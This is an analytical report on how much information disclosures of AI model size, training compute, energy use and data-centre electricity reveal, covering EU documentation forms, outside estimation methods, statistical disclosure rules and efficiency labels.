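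For a mixture-of-experts model, the division gives the number of active parameters, while the total is still known only as a range. Comparing the two shows roughly what fraction of its parameters the model uses for each token, which the 20-word description of the architecture need not include. If the benchmark implied 37 billion active parameters and the total lay between 500 billion and 1 trillion, as with DeepSeek-V3, the authority could tell that the fraction was between one in 27 and one in 14.

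A provider can make the division harder by describing its task without a token count, for instance as answering a set of questions. The European Commission's examples for this field are 5.1 × 10^17 FLOP and a task of 100,000 tokens. A model that matched both would have 2.55 trillion active parameters, though the drafters probably didn't intend them as a pair.

Energy sharpens the compute field less dramatically. Suppose the authority knows at first only that a model's training compute was between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, and the true figure is 2.4 × 10^25:

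| What the authority learns | Remaining range (FLOP) | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| The order of magnitude | 10^25 to 10^26 | 1.6 bits |
| Training energy, with efficiency known to within a factor of two | About 1.7 to 3.4 × 10^25 | 3.3 bits |
| Compute to two significant figures | 2.35 to 2.45 × 10^25 | 7.4 bits |

The energy figure thus lets the authority learn twice as much as intended, but still much less than the AI Office learns from two significant figures. How much the AI Office learns depends on the digits. A figure of 1.1 × 10^25 would give 6.2 bits and one of 9.9 × 10^25 would give 9.4, because the same rounding step is a smaller share of a larger number.

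Combining all the entries narrows the estimate slightly further. In the Llama example, 405 billion parameters and 15 to 25 trillion tokens imply 3.6 to 6.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the authority knew that the chips achieved between 1.2 and 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per kilowatt-hour, the energy would imply 2.6 to 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Only values from 3.6 to 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP fit both ranges, which raises the information gain from 3.3 to 4.2 bits.

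A description of how a figure was calculated can reveal more than the figure itself. If Meta wrote that it had calculated its training energy by multiplying GPU-hours by 700 watts, a national authority could divide the reported energy by 700 watts and get 1.28 to 1.34 million chip-days. National authorities aren't meant to see chip-days, yet this estimate would be more precise than the AI Office's own entry of 1 million, which could stand for anything from 950,000 to 1.5 million.

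The AI Office doesn't need to deduce a model's size or compute, but it can use the fields on its form to work out how a developer runs its hardware. The form's example is a training time of 90 days, with 400,000 A100-days and 200,000 H100-days of use. Dividing each by 90 gives an average of about 4,400 A100s and 2,200 H100s in use at once. The office could combine this with the training compute to estimate what share of their peak speed the chips achieved, which shows how good the developer's training software is.

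Customers don't receive either of the precise fields, so they can't narrow the size range this way. They can still calculate an upper limit on active parameters from how fast the model replies.

### What energy per prompt reveals

Google and OpenAI have each published an energy figure for a typical prompt. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks down Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours for the median Gemini prompt in May 2025. The AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours, and the ordinary processors and memory in the same machines used 0.06. Machines on standby and the building's overhead each added 0.02. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a blog post that an average ChatGPT prompt uses about 0.34 watt-hours. He didn't explain how OpenAI had measured the figure or what it included.

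To estimate a model's size from either figure, a reader needs to know how many active parameters correspond to a watt-hour. Published estimates vary widely. Elsworth and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by the researcher Alex de Vries of 3 watt-hours for GPT-3.5. That estimate assumed 175 billion parameters, or 58 billion per watt-hour. Epoch AI's calculation for GPT-4o implies about 340 billion per watt-hour. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) estimates that a model with 120 billion parameters uses 449 millijoules for each token it reads and 374 for each token it writes. With 500 tokens of each, that is about 1,050 billion parameters per watt-hour.

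| Conversion | Size implied by Google's 0.24 Wh | Size implied by Altman's 0.34 Wh |
|---|---|---|
| De Vries | 14 billion | 20 billion |
| Epoch AI | 82 billion | 117 billion |
| *From Tokens to Watt-hours* | 252 billion | 357 billion |

The largest size in each column is 18 times the smallest. If the true number of active parameters lies between them, Google's figure gives about 0.7 bits of information to someone who started with a range of 10 billion to 1 trillion.

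The conversions also fail on models of known size. Elsworth and colleagues note that two benchmarks of Llama 3.1 70B differed sixfold, at roughly 3,600 and 580 prompts per kilowatt-hour, or 0.28 and 1.7 watt-hours per prompt. Epoch AI's conversion would put the model at 95 billion parameters from one benchmark and 590 billion from the other. *Quantum Combinatorial Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) cites 0.43 watt-hours per query for Llama 3.1 405B, which would convert to about 150 billion parameters. Someone who compared this with the higher figure for the 70B model would conclude that the 70B model was larger.

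Longer answers use more energy whatever the model's size, which is part of why it is hard to work back from an energy figure to a model. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared many models and settings on three hardware platforms. Energy per attempt correlated at 0.70 to 0.79 with the number of tokens a model wrote, but only 0.28 to 0.52 with its active parameters (1 is a perfect correlation). Energy per token also varied by a factor of 3 to 10, even excluding the highest and lowest tenths. Two Gemma models that wrote almost the same number of tokens on the same graphics card differed 23-fold in energy.

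Energy figures reveal a model's size much more clearly when everything else stays the same. *Benchmarking Energy Efficiency of Large Language Models Using vLLM* (2025) ran the Pythia models, which share a design, on the same requests and found that energy per request rose almost in proportion to parameter count. The exception was the 410-million-parameter model, which used about as much energy as the 1-billion-parameter model. A company that published comparable figures for several of its models could therefore reveal their relative sizes, but not their absolute sizes.

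Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours per prompt is more revealing than an ordinary average because it describes a single model. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind the Gemini apps, ranked the models by it, and reported the average for the model that handled the middle prompt. They don't name that model. Altman's figure is an average for ChatGPT as a whole, which a few very long answers can raise considerably, so his higher number is not evidence that OpenAI's models are larger.

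The change over time is also hard to interpret. Google reported that energy for the median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, which implies about 7.9 watt-hours in May 2024. By Epoch AI's conversion, the model would have shrunk from 2.7 trillion active parameters to 82 billion. The model serving the median prompt may well have become smaller, but Elsworth and colleagues also credit speculative decoding, larger batches and number formats with fewer bits, which save energy without removing parameters.

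Outside estimates of energy use don't help a reader infer a model's size. VTC News' *Chatbot AI nào phát thải lớn nhất?* reports figures from the Sustainable AI Group that range from 0.08 watt-hours for an ordinary chat with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 2.8 for Claude Fable 5. The group estimated these from the type and number of chips, how many requests they process together, and the number of tokens, so a model size calculated from them would mostly reflect the group's own assumptions. In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) describe how best-effort estimates of AI's emissions became misinformation as they spread without their context.

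TechRadar's *Why don’t AI companies talk about energy usage?* suggests that energy data could reveal a model's size, architecture or efficiency. A single per-prompt figure is unlikely to reveal size. It is more likely to reveal efficiency, because a rival that knows how much energy its own prompts use can compare that directly with Google's figure.

### What breaks the inference

Llama 3.1 405B is an unusually easy case because it uses all its parameters for every token, Meta trained it on one type of chip, and its fine-tuning was relatively simple. Most of the following complications distort the training figures more than the inference benchmark, which covers one finished model and a task the provider has to describe.

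For a mixture-of-experts model, a parameter estimate based on training compute may match neither the active nor the total parameter count. A model with DeepSeek-V3's parameter counts would need about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. Applying the Chinchilla ratio to that compute gives an estimate of 167 billion parameters, which is 4.5 times the active count and a quarter of the total.

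Reinforcement learning changes the factor of six in the first formula. The model writes many attempts at a task and learns from how well they score. Writing takes two operations per parameter per token and learning takes six, so the total is eight if the developer uses every attempt. If the model learns from only one attempt in ten, the total is 26 for each token it learns from, and a reader who divides by six would greatly overestimate the amount of data. Energy is also a less reliable guide to compute, because chips usually work less efficiently when they write text. If a run spent half its chip time writing at 10 percent of peak speed and half learning at 40 percent, a reader who assumed 40 percent throughout would overestimate the compute by 60 percent, even if power draw stayed the same. Meta avoided the more complex forms of reinforcement learning for Llama 3 because they are less stable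 and harder to scale.

Generating synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, can take more compute than training. Writing 1 trillion tokens with a 405-billion-parameter model takes 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, more than the 7.2 × 10^23 needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. If the provider of the small model reported the two as a single figure, a reader who knew the amount of training data would calculate a size of 17 billion parameters instead of 8 billion.

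Failed runs have a similar effect if the provider counts them. Abandoning a run a third of the way through and starting again would raise the total by a third, and a reader who knew the amount of data in the final run would overestimate the model's size by a third. Small preliminary experiments matter much less. Meta's experiments used at most 10^22 FLOP per model, so a hundred such models would add less than 3 percent to the total.

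Mixed hardware makes it harder to infer compute from energy. An A100 has a peak of 312 trillion operations per second at 400 watts, so it does about 55 percent as much computation per joule as an H100. For the mixture in the form's example, with both types of chip running at the same share of their peak, a reader who assumed they were all H100s would overestimate the compute by 31 percent, while one who assumed they were all A100s would underestimate it by 27 percent.

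Providers may also include different things in a figure. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, they have to count synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as well as the main training run. An annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines gives two methods for estimating training compute, one based on hardware and one on the model's architecture. For Llama 3.1 405B, GPU-hours multiplied by Meta's stated speed give 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP and the six-operations rule gives 3.8 × 10^25, so the choice of method alone can change the first digit. *Training compute thresholds*, a collection of studies on the AI Act, discusses the difficulty of estimating compute for complex architectures.

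The boundary matters even more for energy. Llama's 30.84 million GPU-hours come to 21,600 megawatt-hours at the chips' rated 700 watts, and 32,400 megawatt-hours at the 1,050 watts that Epoch AI assumes for a chip plus its share of the server and building. A provider could enter either total in the form to two significant figures, and a reader who guessed the wrong boundary would misjudge the compute by a factor of 1.5.

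## What outsiders can already estimate without a disclosure

Outsiders can usually estimate a large data centre's power capacity to within about 40 percent from satellite images and public records. Their estimates of closed models are much rougher. Parameter counts can be off by a factor of three or more, and training compute estimates by a factor of 30. The public therefore learns more from an exact figure about a model than from one about a data centre.

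### Counting only what is new

A disclosure leaks only the information it adds to public knowledge, and conditional mutual information measures that amount. For a single figure, the range formula still applies, but the starting range is the range of values still plausible given public estimates.

If an operator reports a capacity of 150 megawatts to two significant figures, the true value lies between 145 and 155. An observer who knew only that the site had between 10 and 1,000 megawatts would gain 6.1 bits from the report. If the observer already had an estimate of 150 megawatts that was accurate to within a factor of 1.4, the starting range would be 107 to 210 megawatts, and the report would add only 3.3 bits because the other 2.8 were already public.

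### Measuring a site from outside

Computers turn almost all their electricity into heat, so a data centre needs cooling equipment in proportion to its power. At most modern AI data centres this equipment stands beside the building or on the roof, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the group's public database of AI data centres, explains how analysts identify the type of cooling and count the units and their fans. A statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products then gives the capacity of each unit, and the analysts calculate:

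power of computing equipment = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. To get the site's total power, the analysts multiply the result by the PUE at peak load, which they usually assume is 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

Outsiders counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each at a Google building in Omaha, and a model estimated the cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit document stated how much water the towers could handle, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

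Permits are also useful where the cooling is hard to see. The air-quality permits that data centres need for their diesel backup generators list the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators often install enough backup for the whole site, but the largest AI data centres increasingly have backup for much less than their peak load. Permit applications for gas turbines may include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. Analysts also use filings from grid operators such as MISO, which announced large new loads in 2024. Company statements are another source. Crusoe, the developer of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, published the site's power capacity and number of GPUs in its impact report.

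For Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates, which ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147.

The cooling model could in theory be wrong by a factor of two, because the same equipment can run at different operating points. In the two cases where Epoch learned the true cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right. In other cases, its results were between 77 and 118 percent of a reference value. These checks somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because some reference values were estimates and Epoch had adjusted the model to fit them. A further analysis suggests that 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

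Larger errors occur when analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch's analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a building on Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, so their first estimate was 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for the building's size. The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious external fans, although each can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch estimates that its database included 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 78 percent.

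Competitors may have better information than the public. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the research firm SemiAnalysis sells companies a model of data centres that also uses satellite images.

### From capacity to electricity and compute

A site's yearly electricity use depends on how much power it can draw and how busy its machines are. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, a Harvard-led study by Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, estimates that 403 large American sites used 93.66 terawatt-hours between May 2024 and April 2025, about 2 percent of national consumption. The researchers took data on the sites from private providers and checked it against satellite images.

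That estimate assumes every site ran at an average of 66.3 percent of capacity. A single rate may work well for the total, where errors at different sites partly cancel, but it can be badly wrong for one site. A 40-megawatt data centre would use 232 gigawatt-hours a year at the assumed rate, 175 at 50 percent and 280 at 80 percent.

Investigate Europe, a group of journalists, published a database of European data centres on 3 December 2026. *Europe’s data centre plans could hike electricity use tenfold, erasing renewable gains* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reports that it contains about 2,900 active and planned sites in 32 countries. The journalists and their partners combined commercial data, operators' declarations, national databases, planning documents and satellite images to estimate energy use, water use and emissions for thousands of individual sites, a level of detail missing from the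 EU's public figures.

*EU's AI Data Center Boom Threatens Climate Targets As Energy Demand Soars*, a second article on the investigation, puts current electricity use at 77 terawatt-hours a year. This could rise to 733 if companies complete every planned project, which the journalists consider unlikely. The data are more complete for some countries than for others, and operators often refused or ignored requests for information. The Commission declined to comment on the findings because it did not know the assumptions or methods behind them.

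To estimate a site's computing capacity, outsiders must also guess which chips it contains. If nobody has reported the type, Epoch AI infers it from the owner's known purchases and the date the site opened. By Epoch's method, an H100 at full load needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the power for servers and other computing equipment. A site with 100 megawatts of computing equipment could therefore hold about 69,000 H100s. Over 90 days at 40 percent of their peak speed, those chips would perform about 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

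This is a rough upper limit on what a developer could train at that site in 90 days. The actual run could be much smaller, because the developer might use only part of the site or also serve customers from it. Epoch sometimes can't tell who uses a data centre, since companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from cloud companies under agreements that are often secret.

### Estimating a closed model's size

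A larger model costs more to run, so its price should partly reflect its size. Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti tested this on models with known parameter counts in *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing* (2026). Price and size were related, but the fitted curve explained only 46 percent of the variation.

The estimates for closed models are implausible. They put Claude Opus 4.6 at 46 trillion parameters and GPT-5.2 Pro at about 145,000 trillion. The researchers call the second figure likely inaccurate, because no other model in their data was nearly as expensive. They also fitted a separate curve for each year. As a result, GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, appears more than six times as large as GPT-5.4, which was released three months later at a higher price. Price depends on profit margins and marketing as well as on computing costs.

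Combining price with speed gives a better estimate. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, models how much more each token costs when a provider makes replies faster, given the limits of its chips and network. An analyst can then look for the model size that fits both the observed speed and the price. According to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*, Epoch AI had earlier used this kind of evidence to estimate the size of GPT-4o, which generated 100 to 150 tokens per second and cost $10 per million tokens. Thompson, who publishes a table of estimated model sizes, quotes Erdil's estimate that OpenAI's o1 has about 200 billion parameters, a figure Erdil said "could easily be off by a factor of 2".

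Other methods infer a model's size from how much text it has memorized. Nikolić has models predict the next word in fragments of famous texts that almost every developer includes in its training data, such as *Alice in Wonderland*. Larger models have memorized more of these texts. The method gives a lower limit on the total parameter count, and for 16 open mixture-of-experts models, this limit never exceeded the true count. A related test identifies the larger of two models. It had precision and recall of about 90 percent on 19 open models that use all their parameters for every token.

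Li's questions about obscure facts rely on the same principle, since a model can't deduce the answers and has to store them. Across 93 open models, each tenfold increase in size raised the share of correct answers by about 16 percentage points. When Li left out one model at a time and predicted its size from the others, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72 percent of the predictions were within a factor of two. The 90 percent interval is a factor of 3.2 in either direction. Some errors were much larger, such as an estimate of about 490 billion parameters for an Nvidia model that has 70 billion.

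The estimates also depend on how the researcher scores the answers. Li's first version estimated GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a LessWrong post by Benjamin and Lawrence, reproduced the analysis and found two problems. Contrary to the paper's description, the code raised negative scores to zero, which inflated the scores of small models. About 9 percent of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to 1.5 trillion and widened the 90 percent interval from a factor of 3.0 to a factor of 5.7.

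Their results for open models show how far both versions were from the truth:

| Model | True parameters | Li's first version | After the corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 32 billion | 34 billion | 23 billion |
| Qwen 3 235B | 235 billion | 113 billion | 145 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 589 billion | 564 billion |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 424 billion | 760 billion |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,040 billion | 3,121 billion | 680 billion |

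Li has since dropped the penalty for wrong answers and removed 89 questions. The revised paper estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Estimates above 1 trillion are especially uncertain because only two of the open models in the calibration are that large. The method also underestimates the size of models that often refuse to answer. The estimate for Claude Opus fell from 892 billion for version 4.5 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which Li attributes to more refusals.

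The methods can also give conflicting estimates. Li's first version estimated that o1 had 3.5 trillion parameters, about 17 times Erdil's figure. The stated margins of error don't overlap, so at least one was too narrow.

### Estimating training compute and architecture

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes how the group estimates training compute for its database of models. If the developer has reported the type and number of chips and the training time, Epoch treats the estimate as accurate to within a factor of three. When it has to guess more of these details, it allows a factor of 10 or 31 in either direction. These ranges are meant to be 90 percent intervals. GPT-4 is in the least certain category because the estimate relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run.

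Outsiders can also estimate training compute from benchmark scores, since models trained with more compute tend to score higher. Analysts fit a curve to the scores of models with known compute and use it to estimate the compute behind a closed model's score. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, Epoch AI found that scores rise by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP. An error of three points in the score would therefore change the compute estimate by a factor of 1.8.

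Better training methods can also raise the score. Li found that GPQA Diamond scores rose by about 2 points a month among open models of the same size. At that rate, six months of progress would raise scores as much as a tenfold increase in compute, although developers may also have spent more compute on the newer models. The test is also a poor guide to model size. It explains 52 percent of the variation, compared with 90 percent for Li's factual questions on the same models.

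Outsiders know less about architecture, but they can infer some of it from response times. Epoch AI measured how long GPT-5.6 and Claude models took to produce their first token as prompts grew longer. For two versions of GPT-5.6, this time rose more and more steeply, as attention would cause it to. Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed a very different pattern. This suggests that the two families process long prompts differently, though the difference could lie in the serving software as well as in the models.

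*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) estimates a model's width, number of layers and parameter count from token probabilities and response times. The researchers tested their method on 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters, so it is unproven on models as large as today's leading ones.

Combining two rough limits can also reveal something about a model's architecture. Suppose a memory test shows that a model has at least 1.5 trillion parameters in total, and the speed of its replies shows that at most 268 billion are active for each token. If both limits are right, the model uses at most 18 percent of its parameters for each token, so it must be a mixture-of-experts model.

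A model's mistakes can reveal which other models it is related to. Li looked at obscure questions that two models both answered wrongly and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro did so 56 percent of the time, compared with a median of zero for models from different companies, which suggests that the two share weights. Many of these comparisons used a few dozen questions or fewer, but a customer might still use such a test to check which earlier model a provider says it built on in the EU's form.

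### What a report would add

The table compares these errors with a number reported to two significant figures, assuming its first two digits are 15, as in the 150-megawatt example. The last column is for an observer who needs the answer only to within a factor of 1.4 in either direction.

| Secret | Error of the public estimate, in either direction | New information in the report | New information the observer needs |
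|---|---|---|---|
| Site's power capacity | Factor of 1.4 | 3.3 bits | None |
| Total parameters, by Li's revised method | Factor of 3.2 | 5.1 bits | 1.8 bits |
| Total parameters, with Benjamin and Lawrence's corrections | Factor of 5.7 | 5.7 bits | 2.4 bits |
| Training compute, with few details known | Factor of 31 | 6.7 bits | 3.4 bits |

The site's error covers 80 percent of estimates and the others 90 percent, so the table slightly exaggerates the difference between sites and models.

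A range can add much less than an exact figure. Suppose OpenAI told customers only that GPT-5.5 has more than 1 trillion parameters, the highest range on the EU's form. Anyone who trusts Li's revised interval would learn nothing, because its lower end is 1.5 trillion. Someone who trusts the interval after Benjamin and Lawrence's corrections, which runs from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion, would gain 0.7 bits of information.

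The amount of training data is harder to estimate than a model's size. Thompson multiplies an estimated parameter count by an assumed number of tokens per parameter. If that ratio could be anywhere from 20 to 2,000, even someone who knew the model's exact size would have a hundredfold range of possible token counts. Disclosing a figure of 2 × 10^13 tokens, rounded to one significant figure as it is for national authorities, would add 3.2 bits of information. Disclosing two significant figures would add about twice as much.

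Outsiders mostly have to assume a typical value for a developer's efficiency, such as Epoch AI's 30 to 50 percent of peak speed. This range is narrow, but it describes the industry and can't show whether one developer is more efficient than another. If a developer disclosed its total training compute and energy use to two significant figures, and both totals covered the same work, a rival could calculate the developer's FLOP per kilowatt-hour to within 10 percent. The information gained, measured in bits, would be modest, but the rival would have no other way to compare the two companies' efficiency.

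Outsiders would also learn a lot from a full description of the architecture, because their evidence on the largest closed models is limited to a few hints from timing and memory tests. Compute and energy totals would add little to those hints, apart from the active parameter count that the EU's inference benchmark gives.

A site's capacity is the least revealing of these figures, at least where the cooling equipment is visible. Its yearly electricity use is more sensitive, because outsiders can combine it with the capacity to work out how busy the machines are. If the operator of a 40-megawatt site reported using 280 gigawatt-hours in a year, a competitor would learn that the site was running at 80 percent of capacity and had little room for new customers.

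## Publishing totals, ranges and labels instead of exact figures

A total hides a data centre's electricity use well if it includes several other sites of similar size, and badly if one or two sites account for nearly all of it. The EU's parameter ranges leave some models' sizes uncertain by a factor of five but reveal others almost exactly. The energy classes that the EU plans to publish for individual data centres don't by themselves reveal how much electricity a site uses, so they protect operators but give neighbours little information.

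### How a total gives away its largest part

Suppose a country has three data centres, each with a different owner, that use 4, 3 and 0.2 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, and a statistics agency publishes only the total of 7.2 TWh. The owner of the second site can subtract its own 3 TWh and learn that the other two use 4.2 TWh together. If it knows that the third site is small, it can guess that the first uses about 4.2 TWh, which is only 5 percent too high.

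The public learns much less from the total than the second owner does. Suppose anyone can estimate each site's yearly use to within 40 percent from satellite images and permits. A newspaper reader who combines these estimates with the total can narrow the range for the first site from 2.4–5.6 TWh to 2.7–5.3 TWh, a gain of 0.4 bits. The second owner has to estimate only the third site's use, so it can narrow the range for the first site to 3.92–4.08 TWh, a gain of 4.4 bits.

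Requiring a minimum number of sites, as the EU does for some of its averages, doesn't prevent this, because the sites can differ greatly in size or share an owner. If one company owned the second and third sites, it could subtract their figures from the total and learn the first site's exact figure. Publishing an average instead of a total makes no difference if readers know how many sites it covers, because they can multiply the two to get the total.

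### The p-percent rule

Statistical agencies use the p-percent rule to find totals that reveal too much about one contributor. They withhold a total if

total − largest − second largest < (p ÷ 100) × largest

The left side is the combined contribution of everyone except the two largest, which is also the error the second-largest contributor makes if it subtracts its own figure and attributes the rest to the largest. With p = 10, the agency wants this error to be at least 10 percent of the largest contribution:

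| Contributions (TWh) | All but the two largest | 10 percent of the largest | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3 and 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Withhold |
| 4, 3 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Publish |
| 4 and 3 | 0 | 0.4 | Withhold |
| 4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Publish |

The agency only has to check how closely the second-largest contributor can estimate the largest. Smaller contributors have less to subtract from the total, so their estimates of the largest are worse. The largest contributor can estimate the second-largest with the same absolute error, but that error is a larger percentage of a smaller figure. In the first row, it would estimate 3.2 TWh instead of 3, which is 6.7 percent too high.

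The rule assumes that the second-largest contributor knows nothing about the smaller ones, which is too optimistic for data centres. If it can estimate the third site's use to within 40 percent, its error in estimating the largest site's use in the first row falls from 0.2 to 0.08 TWh, or 2 percent of that site's use. A stricter version, the pq rule, multiplies the left side by q percent, where contributors can already estimate each other's figures to within q percent. With q = 40 and p = 10, the agency could publish the total only if the smaller sites together used at least 1 TWh.

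Agencies often keep the value of p secret because knowing it can help one owner estimate another's use more closely. Suppose an agency publishes a total of 7.6 TWh and the second owner knows that p is 10. The owner subtracts its own 3 TWh, which leaves 4.6 TWh for the largest site and the smaller sites combined. The smaller sites must together have used at least a tenth as much as the largest site, so the largest site used at most 4.6 ÷ 1.1, or about 4.2 TWh.

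In the United States, the EIA prints a "W" in its tables where a figure would reveal an individual company's data. Withholding one figure may not be enough. If a table shows a regional total of 20 TWh and figures for all but one state that add up to 12.8 TWh, anyone can calculate the missing 7.2 TWh. The agency then has to withhold a second state's figure, even if that figure would be safe to publish by itself. In the EIA's planned survey of data centres, a national total based on about 1,400 responses would probably not reveal any one company's data, but a total for a state with only two or three large operators might.

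### Totals that differ by one site

Two totals can each be safe to publish alone but reveal one site's energy use when subtracted. If an agency reports data-centre electricity use of 30 TWh for a whole country and 26 TWh for the country without its capital, and the capital has only one data centre, that site used 4 TWh. An agency therefore has to check each new table against everything it has already published.

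Totals for successive years cause the same problem when a site opens. Suppose a country's data centres used 2.0 TWh in one year and 2.9 TWh in the next, and only one new site opened. If the older sites' use grew by 0 to 10 percent, the new one used 0.7 to 0.9 TWh. Under the EU's rules, a site that has operated for less than a year reports only on the months it was open. A site that opens in October therefore adds three months of electricity use to the first year's total and twelve to the second, so outsiders have two increases to compare.

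Owners can also expose each other's electricity use by publishing their own. If the smallest of the three sites in the first example published its 0.2 TWh, the second owner could calculate the first site's use exactly. Hale (2026), in *Most data centers are still refusing to say how much water*, reports that 44 of the 186 Dutch data centres above 500 kilowatts had published their electricity use. If the national total includes all 44, a reader can subtract their use from it. The remainder would still reveal fairly little about any one of the other 142, unless a few of them account for most of it.

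### What a parameter range leaves unknown

In the EU's Model Documentation Form, customers see only a range for a model's total parameter count. The table assumes that the reader already knew the model had between 10 billion and 1 trillion parameters and guesses the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale.

| Range on the form | Best guess | Largest possible error | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|
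| 50 to 100 billion | 71 billion | Factor of 1.4 | 2.7 bits |
| 100 to 500 billion | 224 billion | Factor of 2.2 | 1.5 bits |
| 500 billion to 1 trillion | 707 billion | Factor of 1.4 | 2.7 bits |

The first and last of these ranges would each be enough for a rival who needs to know a model's size only to within a factor of 1.4. The ranges are also narrower than the uncertainty in public estimates. Li's test of obscure facts has a margin of error of a factor of 3.2 in either direction, so learning that a model has between 50 and 100 billion parameters would still add 1.7 bits of information to an estimate of 71 billion.

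Ranges protect less when someone can combine several of them. If another country's form put the same model between 300 billion and 1 trillion parameters, a reader of both forms would know that it had between 300 and 500 billion. Regulators could avoid this by using the same boundaries.

Marketing claims can narrow a range too. Suppose a developer announces that its new model has twice as many parameters as the old one, and the forms list the old model at 100 to 500 billion and the new one at 500 billion to 1 trillion. The old model must then have between 250 and 500 billion, which narrows its range from a factor of five to a factor of two.

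### What an efficiency class leaves unknown

The EU's planned label for data centres grades their power usage effectiveness (PUE). The March 2026 draft, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), sets the upper limit at 1.15 for class A, 1.25 for B, 1.35 for C, 1.5 for D, 1.7 for E and 1.9 for F. Class G covers everything above 1.9. The version the Commission adopted in September kept the limits for A and G, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026).

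PUE is a ratio, so it doesn't reveal a site's size. A small data centre that uses 12 gigawatt-hours a year, including 10 for computing equipment, has a PUE of 1.2. A campus that uses 4,800 gigawatt-hours, including 4,000 for computing equipment, has the same PUE, so both would get a B. *Information Is Power* (Maksimov, 2026), which argues for more reporting, points out that PUE also doesn't measure how much computation the chips get from their electricity. A rival therefore can't use the class to compare how efficiently two developers train their models.

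The class becomes useful when someone already knows one of the two energy figures. If a power company's records show a class B site's total electricity use, dividing by 1.15 and by 1.25 gives the computing equipment's share to within 9 percent. The label can also correct outside estimates of a site's power. Epoch AI usually assumes a PUE of 1.4 for data centres outside the largest cloud companies, so a class A label would lower its estimate for such a site by at least 18 percent.

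Two other items on the draft label could reveal much more in combination with local information:

- **Water.** The label has a second class, for litres of fresh water per kilowatt-hour of computing energy. Class C runs from 0.2 to 0.4. If the local water company revealed that a class C site used 100,000 cubic metres of fresh water, its computing equipment must have used between 250 and 500 gigawatt-hours.
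- **Renewable energy.** The draft label shows what percentage of the site's energy comes from on-site generation, from power purchase agreements (long-term contracts with an electricity producer) and from certificates. If 60 percent came from such contracts, and the operator had announced that they supplied the site with 300 gigawatt-hours that year, its total use was 500 gigawatt-hours.

The second calculation would often fail, because one contract can supply several sites. The label itself does not give total electricity use, as InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026) confirms.

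### The EU's published totals

Data centres in the EU used 20.7 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to Commission figures reported by Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster. That was 26 percent more than in 2024, so the 2024 total must have been about 16.4 TWh. *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (The Brussels Times, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate of about 68 TWh for 2024, roughly four times as much.

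A rough check suggests the higher estimate is closer to the truth. The EU had 12 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *eu plans energy standards for data centres amid concerns over soaring power* (2026). If those data centres had used only 20.7 TWh, they would have run at an average of 20 percent of capacity. They would have used about 70 TWh at the 66.3 percent that Guidi and colleagues assumed for large American sites. Part of the gap comes from data centres below the reporting threshold, and the rest presumably comes mostly from larger ones that failed to report.

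Missing reports make the total less useful, but they also protect the sites that did report, because anyone who wants to subtract known sites from a national total has to know which ones it includes. An annual rise may come from new reports instead of higher electricity use, so the 26 percent increase may overstate the real growth.

The labels will remove much of this protection. InfoCom reports that every data centre that has submitted the required data is due to get a public label. Anyone could then list the sites behind a national total. The draft label also includes each site's operator, size category and opening date, so readers could tell when a jump in the total probably came from a single site.

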